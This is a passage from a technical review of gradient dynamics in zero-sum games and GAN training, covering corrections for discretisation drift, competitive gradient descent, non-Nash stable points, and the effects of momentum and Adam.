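Cancelling the interaction terms greatly improved simultaneous training. The best runs matched the Runge–Kutta results and reached the same peak score as Adam, though in more steps. Their scores held up during longer training, whereas Adam's declined. Cancelling the terms also helped at other batch sizes, and it improved FID as well as the Inception Score. Runge–Kutta removes nearly all the drift, while this method leaves the self terms in place, so the similar results suggest that the interaction terms caused most of the harm.

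Many runs still failed. Rosca and colleagues repeated the best setting, with learning rates of 0.01 for the discriminator and 0.005 for the generator, using 50 seeds. More than half of the runs reached an Inception Score above 7, but the failed runs pulled the mean down to 5.61, with a standard deviation of 2.34. When they limited every component of the gradient to between $-0.1$ and 0.1, about 10% more of the runs passed 7 and about 10% fewer failed to learn. They suspect that very large gradients, perhaps early in training, cause the failures.

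Cancelling the terms was also not guaranteed to help at any particular pair of learning rates. It improved the best performance that a search over learning rates could find, which matters in practice but is a weaker result than an improvement at every setting.

In the game $f = xy$, cancelling the interaction terms is not enough to make the players converge. A simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance to the origin by $1 + h^4/4$ instead of $1 + h^2$. For $h = 0.1$, the growth per step falls from 1% to 0.0025%, so the players nearly follow the circles of the original flow. Doubling the penalties that cancel these terms makes the squared distance shrink by about 1% per step. Similarly, Rosca and colleagues find that the Dirac-GAN converges only if the penalties are stronger than the cancelling ones.

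With unequal learning rates, their penalties are slightly stronger than exact cancellation requires. Removing the outward drift in $f = xy$ takes a total correction of $h_xh_y$ per step, but their penalties supply $\tfrac12(h_x^2 + h_y^2)$, which is larger whenever the two rates differ. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.005, it is 25% larger. Some of the improvement in the GANs may therefore come from added damping rather than from removing the drift.

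### Earlier corrections of the same terms

Researchers had already proposed similar penalties for a different reason: to counteract the rotation in the flow itself. *Symplectic gradient adjustment*, or SGA, is the method that Letcher and colleagues derive from the decomposition of the game Jacobian. It replaces the simultaneous gradient $\xi$ with

$$\xi + \lambda A^\top\xi,$$

where $A$ is the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For $f = xy$, the simultaneous gradient is $(y, -x)$ and $A^\top\xi$ is $(x, y)$. Descending along the sum makes the players rotate as before but also pulls them towards the origin.

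The adjustment is always perpendicular to $\xi$. In a potential game, $A$ is zero and SGA reduces to ordinary gradient descent. In a Hamiltonian game, the adjustment is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$. The original flow conserves this quantity, but the adjustment makes SGA reduce it. Letcher and colleagues prove that SGA converges to any stable point from nearby starts if the learning rate is small enough and $\lambda$ is positive and below $4/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the symmetric part $S$. Computing the adjustment takes about as much computation as two extra passes of backpropagation.

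In a zero-sum game, SGA amounts to adding $\tfrac\lambda2$ times the opponent's squared gradient norm to each player's loss. When both players use learning rate $h$ and $\lambda = h/2$, these are the penalties that cancel the interaction terms. Letcher and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ by default, which is 200 times that value at a learning rate of 0.01.

*Consensus optimisation*, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead adds a multiple of the gradient of $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$ in every game. In a zero-sum game, this penalises each player for both players' gradient norms, which opposes the interaction terms and strengthens the self terms. Two other methods each add only one of the cross penalties. Nagarajan and Kolter penalise the generator for a large discriminator gradient, while the later ODE-GAN penalises the discriminator for a large generator gradient. The table lists the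 terms for zero-sum GANs, where $\eta$ is an adjustable strength.

| Method | Added to the discriminator's loss | Added to the generator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the interaction terms | $\frac{h_D}{4}\lVert g_G\rVert^2$ | $\frac{h_G}{4}\lVert g_D\rVert^2$ |
| SGA | $\frac\lambda2\lVert g_G\rVert^2$ | $\frac\lambda2\lVert g_D\rVert^2$ |
| Consensus optimisation | $\eta(\lVert g_D\rVert^2 + \lVert g_G\rVert^2)$ | $\eta(\lVert g_D\rVert^2 + \lVert g_G\rVert^2)$ |
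| Nagarajan and Kolter | none | $\eta\lVert g_D\rVert^2$ |
| ODE-GAN | $\eta\lVert g_G\rVert^2$ | none |

*Optimistic gradient descent* corrects the drift without computing second derivatives. It adds the latest change in the gradient to the current gradient, so the players use $2\xi_t - \xi_{t-1}$ in place of $\xi_t$. Since the last step moved the parameters by roughly $-h\xi$, the gradient has changed by about $-hJ\xi$. Simultaneous steps follow the flow $-\xi - \tfrac h2J\xi$, and the extra term adds $hJ\xi$ to give $-\xi + \tfrac h2J\xi$. Optimistic steps therefore reverse the drift, including the self terms, rather than cancel it. Daskalakis and Panageas show that this makes the equilibrium of $f = xy$ stable for learning rates below ½.

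For the damped rotation with a learning rate of 0.2, the methods compare as follows.

| Update | Average change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| Original flow, for time 0.2 | −1.8% |
| Simultaneous | +0.2% |
| Alternating | −1.8% |
| Simultaneous, interaction terms cancelled | −1.8% |
| Optimistic | −4.0% |
| SGA, $\lambda = 1$ | −19.7% |
| Consensus optimisation, $\eta = \frac12$ | −19.4% |

The cancelling coefficients, which Rosca and colleagues call optimal, are optimal only for reproducing the original flow. A much stronger penalty brings the players to this equilibrium far sooner. On the GANs, however, the cancelling coefficients did well against the alternatives. Rosca and colleagues ran SGA and consensus optimisation with fixed coefficients of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the results depended heavily on the choice. The best SGA runs scored about as well as those with cancelled interaction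 terms but varied more. In a zero-sum game the penalties have the same form, so the comparison with SGA is between coefficients. It suggests that scaling them with the learning rate saves some tuning.

Letcher and colleagues report better results for SGA, but on much easier tasks. On data from 16 clusters in a plane, ordinary simultaneous training failed completely and SGA converged quickly. On data from a 75-dimensional Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions, a GAN trained with RMSProp, an optimiser related to Adam, learned the correct spread in only one direction. SGA learned approximately the correct spread in every direction.

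### Corrections that attract players to bad points

A correction that suppresses rotation can also draw the players towards points they should avoid. Consensus optimisation can do this even when both players share one loss. If they both minimise $-\tfrac\kappa2(x^2+y^2)$, the origin has the highest loss but also the smallest gradient. Letcher and colleagues show that a strong enough gradient penalty makes the players converge to it.

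SGA leaves that example alone because it has no rotation, but it can fail when rotation is strong. Suppose the losses are

$$L_1 = -\tfrac\varepsilon2x^2 - xy, \qquad L_2 = -\tfrac\varepsilon2y^2 + xy,$$

with $\varepsilon$ small and positive. Each player's own curvature at the origin is negative, and the original flow spirals away. SGA pulls the players back in if $\lambda$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Letcher and colleagues therefore estimate from the gradients whether the flow is heading towards an equilibrium or away from one, and make $\lambda$ negative in the second case.

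Daskalakis and Panageas found a similar drawback to optimistic steps. They built a two-variable game with several stationary points and ran it from 10,000 random starts. Simultaneous gradient descent reached the local Nash equilibrium from 78% of the starts and a stable point that is not a local Nash equilibrium from 19%. Optimistic descent reached the equilibrium from only 35.4% and ended at one of two other points from 54.8%. One of those points is unstable under ordinary simultaneous steps, so here the drift kept the players away from a bad outcome. In a second game, with ten parameters, optimistic descent reached a known equilibrium more often than simultaneous descent (87% versus 79.3%).

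### Where the drift does less harm

Rosca and colleagues tested whether stronger self terms help GAN training by doubling them while cancelling the interaction terms. This sometimes improved on plain gradient descent but did worse than cancelling only the interaction terms. The result doesn't show that the self terms are harmful at their natural strength, because doubling them may have been too much. The theory gives the coefficient that removes a term, but not how much extra would be useful.

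With alternating updates, any correction helped less. Cancelling both interaction terms could make training worse, but cancelling only the discriminator's term improved results somewhat and made them less sensitive to the learning rates. This fits the predicted signs, since alternating updates usually turn the generator's term into a penalty but not the discriminator's. Giving a player several updates per turn helped at some learning rates and hurt at others.

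The most important exception is the usual non-zero-sum GAN loss, in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$. When Rosca and colleagues switched to this loss, simultaneous and alternating updates performed about equally well, and explicit penalties had a very different effect than with the zero-sum loss. They conclude that the effect of drift has to be analysed separately for each game. Practitioners who use the usual loss therefore have much less reason to expect a benefit from cancelling the interaction terms.

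In the common-payoff experiment on MNIST, by contrast, alternating updates did worse than simultaneous ones, as the theory predicts. Rosca and colleagues trained a network with layers of 100, 100, 100 and 10 units for 1,000 steps, using a learning rate of 0.08 and five seeds. With the GAN results, this is good evidence for the effect of the interaction terms, since a general advantage of alternating updates would have appeared in both kinds of game.

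The instability of the alternating runs is still surprising, because alternating steps tolerate larger learning rates near a minimum of a shared loss. For $E = \tfrac12(x^2+y^2) + 0.9xy$, the sharpness is 1.9 and simultaneous steps diverge for learning rates above about 1.05. Alternating steps converge for learning rates up to 2, because the limit for each move depends only on the curvature in that player's own direction, which is 1. Alternating updates could therefore let a network settle in sharper regions than simultaneous updates would. This might explain some of the larger gradients on MNIST without an added term that rewards them. Measuring the sharpness during training would help to tell the two explanations apart.

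## Joint training as a possible cause of GAN success

Interaction terms can destabilise GAN training, but GANs also seem to depend on both networks continuing to learn. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, trained three standard kinds of GAN on both handwritten digits and photographs of faces, with 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000 updates. In all six cases the generator's loss fell quickly and its images deteriorated badly. The trained networks were therefore probably not at a local Nash equilibrium.

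Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) had already argued in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* that joint training is the main reason GANs work. They claimed that training both networks together stabilises good generators that would be unstable if one network trained alone.

### The GAN dilemma

GAN theory usually assumes an optimal discriminator. The generator's loss then measures the distance between the distributions of generated and real images, and training reduces this distance. Schäfer and colleagues think every explanation of this kind has one of two problems.

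An unrestricted discriminator can always win. Because the training set is finite, the discriminator can output 1 on the training images and 0 on everything else. Against any generator whose output varies continuously, this raises the GAN's value $V$ to its maximum of zero. A generator of near-perfect photographs then scores no better than a generator of noise. More data would not solve the problem, because the discriminator could still exploit the slightest mismatch between the real and generated images.

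The alternative is to make the discriminator treat similar images similarly, which requires a measure of similarity. The Wasserstein GAN limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change as the image changes, and most versions measure the change in the image by the Euclidean distance between pixel values. This distance matches human perception poorly. Schäfer and colleagues compare three pairs of pictures, and the distance is largest between a rough-textured picture and a slightly warped copy that looks identical. The distance is large because the warping puts dark pixels where bright ones had been.

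They also cite a large comparison from 2017 that gave each GAN loss the same tuning budget and found no systematic differences in performance. In another study they cite, one method produced worse-looking images than an ordinary Wasserstein GAN, even though it approximated the Wasserstein distance more accurately.

The first half of the dilemma assumes a more powerful discriminator than any real network. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), GAN theory for finite samples becomes meaningful when the class of discriminators is restricted, and training dynamics are a separate issue. However, Schäfer and colleagues argue that real discriminators approach perfect accuracy if training continues, which is unsurprising for networks that can fit random labels.

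The second half is weaker, because an imperfect measure of similarity may still be good enough. Schäfer and colleagues speak of the "limited success" of gradient penalties, meaning penalties on the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image, not its parameters. But *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) describes a GAN with such penalties that outperforms StyleGAN2, a leading earlier model. It also proves that small gradient steps converge near a suitable equilibrium, under certain assumptions. The penalties may help for another reason too: *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) derives them from a maximum-margin discriminator, which gives the generator more useful gradients. (A margin also depends on a choice of distance, so this doesn't remove the need for one.)

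The dilemma is therefore a good reason to doubt that the choice of divergence explains the quality of the images, but it doesn't show that joint training does.

### A point that is stable only under joint training

Schäfer and colleagues define *implicit competitive regularisation* as the appearance of stable points or regions under joint training that do not exist when one player trains by gradient descent and the other stays fixed. They count alternating updates as joint training. Their example is the game

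$$f(x, y) = x^2 + 10xy + y^2,$$

where $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises. The origin is the worst possible point for $y$: with $x = 0$, the value is $y^2$, and any move improves it. If $y$ trains alone, it runs off to infinity from almost every start. A simultaneous step with learning rates $h_x$ and $h_y$ multiplies $(x, y)$ by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-2h_x & -10h_x \\ 10h_y & 1+2h_y \end{pmatrix}.$$

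The players converge to the origin if both eigenvalues of this matrix have modulus below 1. The table gives the modulus for the three pairs of learning rates that Schäfer and colleagues used, and for alternating steps at the same rates with $x$ moving first.

| $h_x$ | $h_y$ | Modulus, simultaneous | Modulus, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.96 (converges) | 0.91 (converges) |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.04 (diverges) | 0.998 (converges) |
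| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.12 (diverges) | 1.08 (diverges) |

For simultaneous steps, the eigenvalues are a complex pair in all three cases, and the square of their modulus is

$$1 - 2(h_x - h_y) + 96\,h_xh_y.$$

The middle term compares the pull of $x$ towards the origin with the push of $y$ away from it. The $10xy$ term makes the players rotate, so neither direction acts alone for long, and the pull outweighs the push if $x$ learns faster. The last term comes from the finite step size and is always destabilising. It shrinks faster than the middle term as the steps get smaller, so reducing both learning rates while keeping their ratio at nine to one keeps the origin stable.

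Implicit competitive regularisation is thus a different effect from discretisation drift. It is already present in the flow, and in this game the drift from simultaneous steps works against it. At equal learning rates the flow only circles the origin, so the divergence at $(0.03, 0.03)$ comes entirely from the finite steps. Updating the players in turn removes it.

### From slow learning to good images

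The game shows that joint training can stabilise a point, but not why the points it stabilises should have good generators. To explain this, Schäfer and colleagues hypothesise that neural network discriminators learn to detect a flaw in the generated images faster the more visually prominent it is. They also argue that joint training selectively stabilises generators against which the discriminator can improve only slowly. If both claims hold, joint training favours generators without obvious flaws.

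The argument for the thesis uses the same kind of game. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the second derivatives $f_{xx}$, $f_{xy}$ and $f_{yy}$. Small enough steps converge if $h_xa > h_yc$ and $b^2 > ac$, even when $c$ is positive and $y$ is at its worst point. A small $h_y$ represents a discriminator that learns slowly because the generator is good. This is only an analogy, because in a real GAN the user sets the learning rate, while the speed of learning depends on the data and the network.

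To test the hypothesis, Schäfer and colleagues stopped GAN training on CIFAR-10 at different times to get generators of different quality, then trained a new discriminator against each frozen generator. Each discriminator began as a network that could already classify CIFAR-10 images, so that learning basic visual features would not affect the comparison. All the discriminators eventually became almost perfect, but they improved more slowly against generators with higher Inception Scores, as the hypothesis predicts. The Inception Score is itself computed with a neural network, so the experiment provides less evidence about human perception. It also doesn't separate visual prominence from other differences between early and late generators.

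In a second experiment, Schäfer and colleagues tested for the stabilising effect directly. They trained a GAN on MNIST for 9,000 steps, until it produced good digits, and saved both networks. When they continued training only the discriminator, its loss soon fell almost to zero. When they continued training both networks, the loss stayed roughly stable, and the discriminator moved away from its saved state much more slowly, as measured by its weights and by its outputs on 500 real and 500 generated images. They also trained the generator against the discriminator that had trained alone, and that discriminator's loss rose sharply within a few steps, whereas the saved discriminator's loss rose slowly in the same test.

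Joint training holds the discriminator back, at least for a while, though Schäfer and colleagues note that the jointly trained networks would also diverge eventually. However, the thesis is that good generators are stabilised more than bad ones, and this experiment had no bad generator for comparison. A discriminator may well improve faster against any frozen generator than against one that keeps adapting.

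Their third experiment is a toy model in which joint training approximates a projection. The generator and discriminator are networks with 28 weights each. The generator outputs a pair of positive numbers whose product is at most about 2.72, so it can't reach the target $(2, 2)$, whose product is 4. When the discriminator was equally sensitive to both coordinates, the generator kept switching between matching one and matching the other. When errors in the second coordinate were scaled down by a factor of 100, the generator spent long periods with the first coordinate correct. That is roughly the closest reachable point if errors in the first coordinate count far more, although the generator was not given this weighting.

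Schäfer and colleagues believe that GANs do the same with images, using the discriminator's learning speed as a stand-in for visual similarity. The toy model shows that this is possible, but the effect was temporary and appeared in only 13 of 20 runs.

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) give better evidence that real GANs settle at such points. They trained GANs on a mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and examined the best-performing parameters. The gradients there were small, and in most cases the eigenvalues they computed for the game Jacobian had positive real parts, which indicates a stable point. But the Hessian of the generator's own loss had clearly negative eigenvalues, so the generator was at a saddle point and could have lowered its loss with the discriminator held fixed.

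Berard and colleagues call this *dynamic stability* and compare it to a ball on a saddle, which would roll off if the saddle stood still but stays near the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough. Their results fit the definition of implicit competitive regularisation better than they fit the thesis, which is about discriminators that could improve but do so slowly. They consistently found the *generator* at a saddle point, but report this for the discriminator only in the non-zero-sum GAN on CIFAR-10.

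### Competitive gradient descent

If joint training stabilises good generators, an optimiser that strengthens this effect should produce better images. Schäfer and colleagues used *competitive gradient descent* (CGD), which Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019) had designed to find Nash equilibria.

A gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty on the length of the step. In a game, the linear approximation leaves out how one player's move changes the value of the other's. CGD includes this with a product term. For a zero-sum game $f$, let $u$ and $v$ be the two players' moves and $B = \nabla^2_{xy}f$. At every step the players solve the small game

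$$\min_u\; u^\top\nabla_xf + u^\top Bv + \tfrac{1}{2h}\|u\|^2, \qquad \max_v\; v^\top\nabla_yf + u^\top Bv - \tfrac{1}{2h}\|v\|^2.$$

It has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which gives the update

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = -h\,(I + hA)^{-1}\xi = -h\,(\xi - hA\xi + h^2A^2\xi - \cdots),$$

where $\xi$ is the simultaneous gradient and $A$ is the antisymmetric part of the game Jacobian. The series converges if $h$ is small enough. Its first term is the ordinary simultaneous step, which is each player's best move if the opponent stays still. Keeping two terms gives the best reply to an opponent who takes an ordinary step, and each further term adds another round of anticipation.

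On $f = xy$, CGD divides $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + h^2$ at every step, whereas simultaneous steps multiply it by the same factor. On $x^2 + 10xy + y^2$ with both learning rates at 0.03, the eigenvalues of the update have modulus 1.04 for simultaneous steps and about 0.96 for CGD. CGD therefore converges to the worst point for $y$, which isn't a Nash equilibrium, although CGD is an algorithm for finding Nash equilibria. Both examples support the claim that CGD strengthens implicit competitive regularisation.

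Other corrections need smaller steps when the players interact strongly. Schäfer and Anandkumar prove local convergence results for CGD that only improve with stronger interaction, although each player's own curvature still limits the step size. When they trained a GAN on a mixture of two Gaussians, the other methods diverged at all five step sizes, while CGD found the distribution's main features each time.

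For CIFAR-10, Schäfer and colleagues combined CGD with learning rates that adapt to the size of recent gradients, as in RMSProp. They took an existing network built for the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, removed the penalty, and trained it with adaptive CGD. This gave the highest Inception Score of any combination they tried, about 10% above the original version trained with Adam, and the FID results were consistent. Across the losses and regularisers they compared, adaptive CGD was often significantly better than Adam and rarely significantly worse. It behaved erratically only with the original GAN loss and little or no regularisation, where it still beat Adam.

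The adaptive CGD update contains the inverse of a very large matrix. The algorithm approximates this inverse iteratively, and each iteration requires further second-derivative products. Adaptive CGD was significantly slower than Adam with spectral normalisation when measured by the number of gradient and second-derivative computations.

### What the better scores can show

Schäfer and colleagues treat these scores as further evidence that implicit competitive regularisation is a key factor in GAN performance. The inference is weak, because CGD changes more than one thing.

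The first two terms of the CGD update are symplectic gradient adjustment with $\lambda = h$, twice the value needed to cancel the interaction terms of the drift. To leading order, CGD therefore reverses the sign of those terms. Since cancelling them was enough to improve the GANs of Rosca and colleagues, CGD might produce better images because it undoes the harm of finite steps, whether or not joint training favours good generators.

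The settings were also unequal. Schäfer and colleagues did not run Adam with the unregularised Wasserstein loss, so the best result, which used CGD, has no exact counterpart. The Wasserstein GAN with Adam and a gradient penalty made five discriminator updates per generator update, while the best CGD run made one. With the original loss, Adam used the non-zero-sum version for the generator and CGD used the zero-sum one. Schäfer and colleagues chose the non-zero-sum version to help Adam, which failed completely on the zero-sum loss, but as a result the two optimisers were tested on different games.

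Very small steps or an accurate solver would distinguish between the explanations better, because they remove the drift but leave any stabilising effect of the flow itself. Rosca and colleagues' good results with Runge–Kutta are compatible with Schäfer and colleagues' thesis but don't test it. A direct test would compare good and bad generators and measure how strongly joint training stabilises each.

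### Whether stable points that are not Nash equilibria are a defect

Many researchers consider convergence to the same points a fault of gradient descent. In *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) argue that these points have no meaning in the game, since at least one player could do better by moving alone, and that they exist only because of how the players learn. They show that consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment can also converge to them. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) attributes instability in GAN training to such points.

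Mazumdar and colleagues' remedy, *local symplectic surgery*, cancels the antisymmetric part of the game Jacobian near every stationary point. Only the symmetric part then determines stability, and local Nash equilibria are the only stationary points that attract the players. They tested the method on a small GAN trained on eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. Simultaneous descent soon led to *mode collapse*, in which the generator covers only part of the data, while their method learned all eight clusters from the same initial weights. However, they don't show that the collapsed generator was at a stable non-Nash point, and one small example can't show that such points are usually bad.

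Their argument also assumes that the best solution is a local Nash equilibrium. This is true if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, but Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that it can be false otherwise. Suppose the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator can produce only normal distributions with a standard deviation of at most 1. In a Wasserstein GAN, the best generator has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its output is too concentrated, so the best discriminator, $D(x) = |x|$, gives higher scores to points further from zero. If this discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower its loss by shifting its whole output to one side, which makes it a worse model of the data. The best generator is therefore not part of a Nash equilibrium, and this game has none.

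An algorithm that converges only to Nash equilibria cannot converge in a game that has none. Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may diverge in such a game. On $x^2 + 10xy + y^2$, which has no Nash equilibrium, $y$ goes to infinity under the algorithm's flow.

Some of these points make sense if the players move in order. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader chooses first, knowing that the other player will give its best reply. Suppose $y$ leads in $x^2 + 10xy + y^2$. The best reply of $x$ is $-5y$, which makes the value $-24y^2$, so $y$ does best by staying at zero. Schäfer and colleagues similarly explain that $y$ stays at its apparently worst point because $x$ could punish any move. Ordinary gradient steps don't anticipate a reply, so this describes the outcome, not how the players reach it. In the usual theory of GANs, the generator leads, which is the opposite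 order. For that order, *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) shows that some, but not all, of the stable points that aren't Nash equilibria satisfy necessary conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Stability also depends on the learning rates. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) gives an example in which a point that is neither kind of equilibrium is stable at equal learning rates but becomes unstable at a finite ratio between them. In the quadratic game, the flow stops converging to the origin once $y$ learns as fast as $x$. The Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty commonly uses five discriminator updates per generator update, which suggests that GANs don't need a slow discriminator. An explicit penalty may replace whatever stability a slow discriminator provides.

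Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. According to *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), CGD fails to find the best strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard test of cooperation. For GANs, *Interaction Matters* (2018) left open whether players who converge to a stable point learn the data better than players who keep oscillating. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) describes a favourable case, a GAN with a statistically consistent equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium. With enough data, gradient training near this point leaves the generator's error almost unchanged.

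## Momentum, Adam and gradient noise in zero-sum games

Most GAN researchers train with Adam, which reuses past gradients, rather than with plain gradient steps. With a single loss, raising the momentum parameter $\beta$ strengthens the implicit penalty on large gradients. But Feng and colleagues found that in zero-sum games where the players interact strongly, a lower $\beta$, even a negative one, tends to give smaller gradients. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* extends this claim to both of Adam's decay rates.

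### Heavy-ball momentum

Suppose $x$ minimises $f$, $y$ maximises it, and both use heavy-ball momentum with simultaneous updates. Feng and colleagues show that $x$ then approximately descends, and $y$ ascends, the function

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}f + \frac{h(1+\beta)}{4(1-\beta)^3}\big(\|\nabla_x f\|^2 - \|\nabla_y f\|^2\big).$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the modified game for plain simultaneous steps. The leading factor is the change in speed, and the second coefficient reflects the age of the gradients, as it does for a single loss. The average gradient that momentum uses is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps old, which adds to the half-step delay of a plain step. The total delay in steps is therefore

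$$\frac12 + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = \frac{1+\beta}{2(1-\beta)},$$

which is 9.5 at $\beta = 0.9$, one half at $\beta = 0$ and one sixth at $\beta = -0.5$. A negative $\beta$ subtracts part of the previous movement, which amounts to a slight extrapolation forwards.

When the players circle an equilibrium, an out-of-date gradient pushes them outwards. In the modified game, $x$ tries to reduce $\|\nabla_x f\|^2$ and $y$ tries to increase it. If $c$ is the coefficient of the gradient terms, these two efforts change $\|\nabla_x f\|^2$ at the rates

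$$-4c\,\|\nabla^2_{xx}f\,\nabla_x f\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad +4c\,\|\nabla^2_{yx}f\,\nabla_x f\|^2.$$

The second rate dominates if the mixed derivatives are much larger than each player's own second derivatives. Lowering $\beta$ lowers $c$, which weakens an effect that enlarges the gradients. The same applies to $\|\nabla_y f\|^2$.

Because $\beta$ also changes the speed, a fair comparison should divide out the factor $1/(1-\beta)$. This leaves a coefficient of $h(1+\beta)/4(1-\beta)^2$, which still rises with $\beta$. Relative to its value without momentum, the coefficient is 6 times as large at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.22 times as large at $\beta = -0.5$. If we also adjust $h$ to keep the speed fixed, these ratios become 3 and ⅓. The argument about the drift therefore doesn't depend on the change in speed.

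But the size of the gradients during a run does depend on speed. In the damped rotation, whose game Jacobian has eigenvalues $0.09 \pm i$, the gradient norm is proportional to the distance from equilibrium. After 1,000 simultaneous steps with $h = 0.01$, about 30% of the distance remains with $\beta = 0.5$, 43% with $\beta = 0$ and 55% with $\beta = -0.5$. Although the interaction is strong, the largest $\beta$ gives the smallest gradients, because the drift is weak at this step size and faster movement matters more. Feng and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the $\beta$ with the fastest local convergence is positive. Their thesis that smaller $\beta$ leads to smaller gradients therefore holds only if the steps are large enough for the drift to matter.

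### Taking turns

With alternating updates, the second player sees the opponent's position one step later than it would with simultaneous updates. Its delay in responding to the opponent falls by one step, to

$$\frac{1+\beta}{2(1-\beta)} - 1 = \frac{3\beta-1}{2(1-\beta)}.$$

If $y$ moves second, its coefficient for ascending $\|\nabla_x f\|^2$ becomes $h(3\beta-1)/4(1-\beta)^3$. This is negative for $\beta < \tfrac13$, so $y$ helps reduce its opponent's gradient norm. The first player's terms don't change.

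In $f = xy$, the two players' interaction coefficients are proportional to $1+\beta$ and $3\beta-1$. These add up to $4\beta$, so the combined effect is inward only if $\beta$ is negative. A $\beta$ below ⅓ is not enough for convergence, because the first player's interaction term still pushes outwards. The table gives the average change per step in the squared distance to the origin for $xy$ with $h = 0.1$, and the largest stable $h$ for simultaneous steps in the damped rotation.

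| $\beta$ | $xy$, simultaneous | $xy$, alternating | Damped rotation, largest stable $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +9.3% | +6.6% | 0.030 |
| 0 | +1.0% | 0 | 0.179 |
| −0.5 | +0.15% | −0.30% | 0.755 |

Negative momentum reduces the divergence of simultaneous steps in $xy$ but can't stop it. In the damped rotation, it allows a step about four times as large as plain descent does, or nearly three times as large after correcting for speed. The step-size limit there peaks near $\beta = -0.85$ and falls to zero as $\beta$ approaches $-1$, whereas the modified flow predicts that the limit keeps rising as $\beta$ decreases. With a single loss, by contrast, positive momentum raises the limit.

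Feng and colleagues also prove that alternating updates speed up local convergence when interaction is strong and steps are small, but their formula overstates the gain by a factor of two. At $\beta = 0$, the formula implies that alternating updates converge in the game $xy$, but they stay on a closed curve. Simultaneous updates can converge faster if one player's own curvature is large, as in their example $2.537x^2 + 0.801xy - 0.0003y^2$.

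### Negative momentum outside quadratic games

Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, credit negative momentum to Gidel and colleagues. In 2019 that group noticed that GAN researchers had been using lower and lower momentum values, tried negative ones, and proved that they make alternating updates converge in bilinear games. For years afterwards, nobody knew whether negative momentum would work from every starting point in games with nonlinear gradients, except those with strong curvature for both players.

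Shugart and colleagues prove that it does whenever $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, has a saddle point, and has gradients that change by at most $L$ times the distance moved. With alternating updates, $\beta = -\tfrac12$ and $h = 1/(5L)$, the average squared gradient norm over $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{300L^2D^2}{T},$$

where $D$ is the initial distance from the saddle point. Averaging gradient norms along the run is also how Feng and colleagues measure whether GANs visit regions with small gradients. The bound holds in any number of dimensions and does not require averaging the parameters, which would be awkward for a neural network.

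When both players have strong curvature, convergence is exponential and its speed depends on the order of updates. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of $L$ to the smallest curvature, alternating updates with negative momentum need a number of steps proportional to $\kappa$, which is the best possible for methods that use only gradients. Simultaneous updates with negative momentum need at least $\kappa^{1.5}$ steps, up to constants, so they are roughly ten times slower when $\kappa = 100$. These guarantees do not extend to GANs, whose losses are not convex–concave, but they show that the benefit is not limited to linearised games.

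### The sign of Adam's correction

Let $g$ be one component of a player's gradient and $\delta$ its change per step. If $g$ changes slowly and the small constant $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the numerator of Adam's step (with decay rate $\beta$) and its denominator (with decay rate $\rho$) are approximately

$$g - \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |g|\Big(1 - \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\frac{\delta}{g}\Big).$$

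Their ratio is

$$\frac{1}{|g|}\Big(g - \frac K2\delta\Big), \qquad K = \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The delay is now $K/2$ steps. The extra half step of plain gradient descent is missing, because to leading order Adam's step depends only on the sign of $g$, which normally stays the same during a step. In a game, $\delta$ reflects the movements of both players, and substituting them gives the modified game

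$$f + \frac{hK}{2}\big(\|\nabla_x f\|_1 - \|\nabla_y f\|_1\big),$$

which $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises. If $K$ is positive, each player penalises its own gradient and rewards its opponent's, as with plain simultaneous steps. If $K$ is negative, both signs reverse: each player favours a large gradient for itself and a small one for its opponent.

At $\beta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.9$, $K = 1 - 19 = -18$. Adam then moves approximately as if it used the gradient from nine steps ahead. This should damp the rotation, much as in optimistic gradient descent, which uses an estimate of the gradient one step ahead. Lowering $\beta$ or raising $\rho$ makes $K$ more negative and should strengthen the damping. When there is only one loss, the same changes favour larger gradients.

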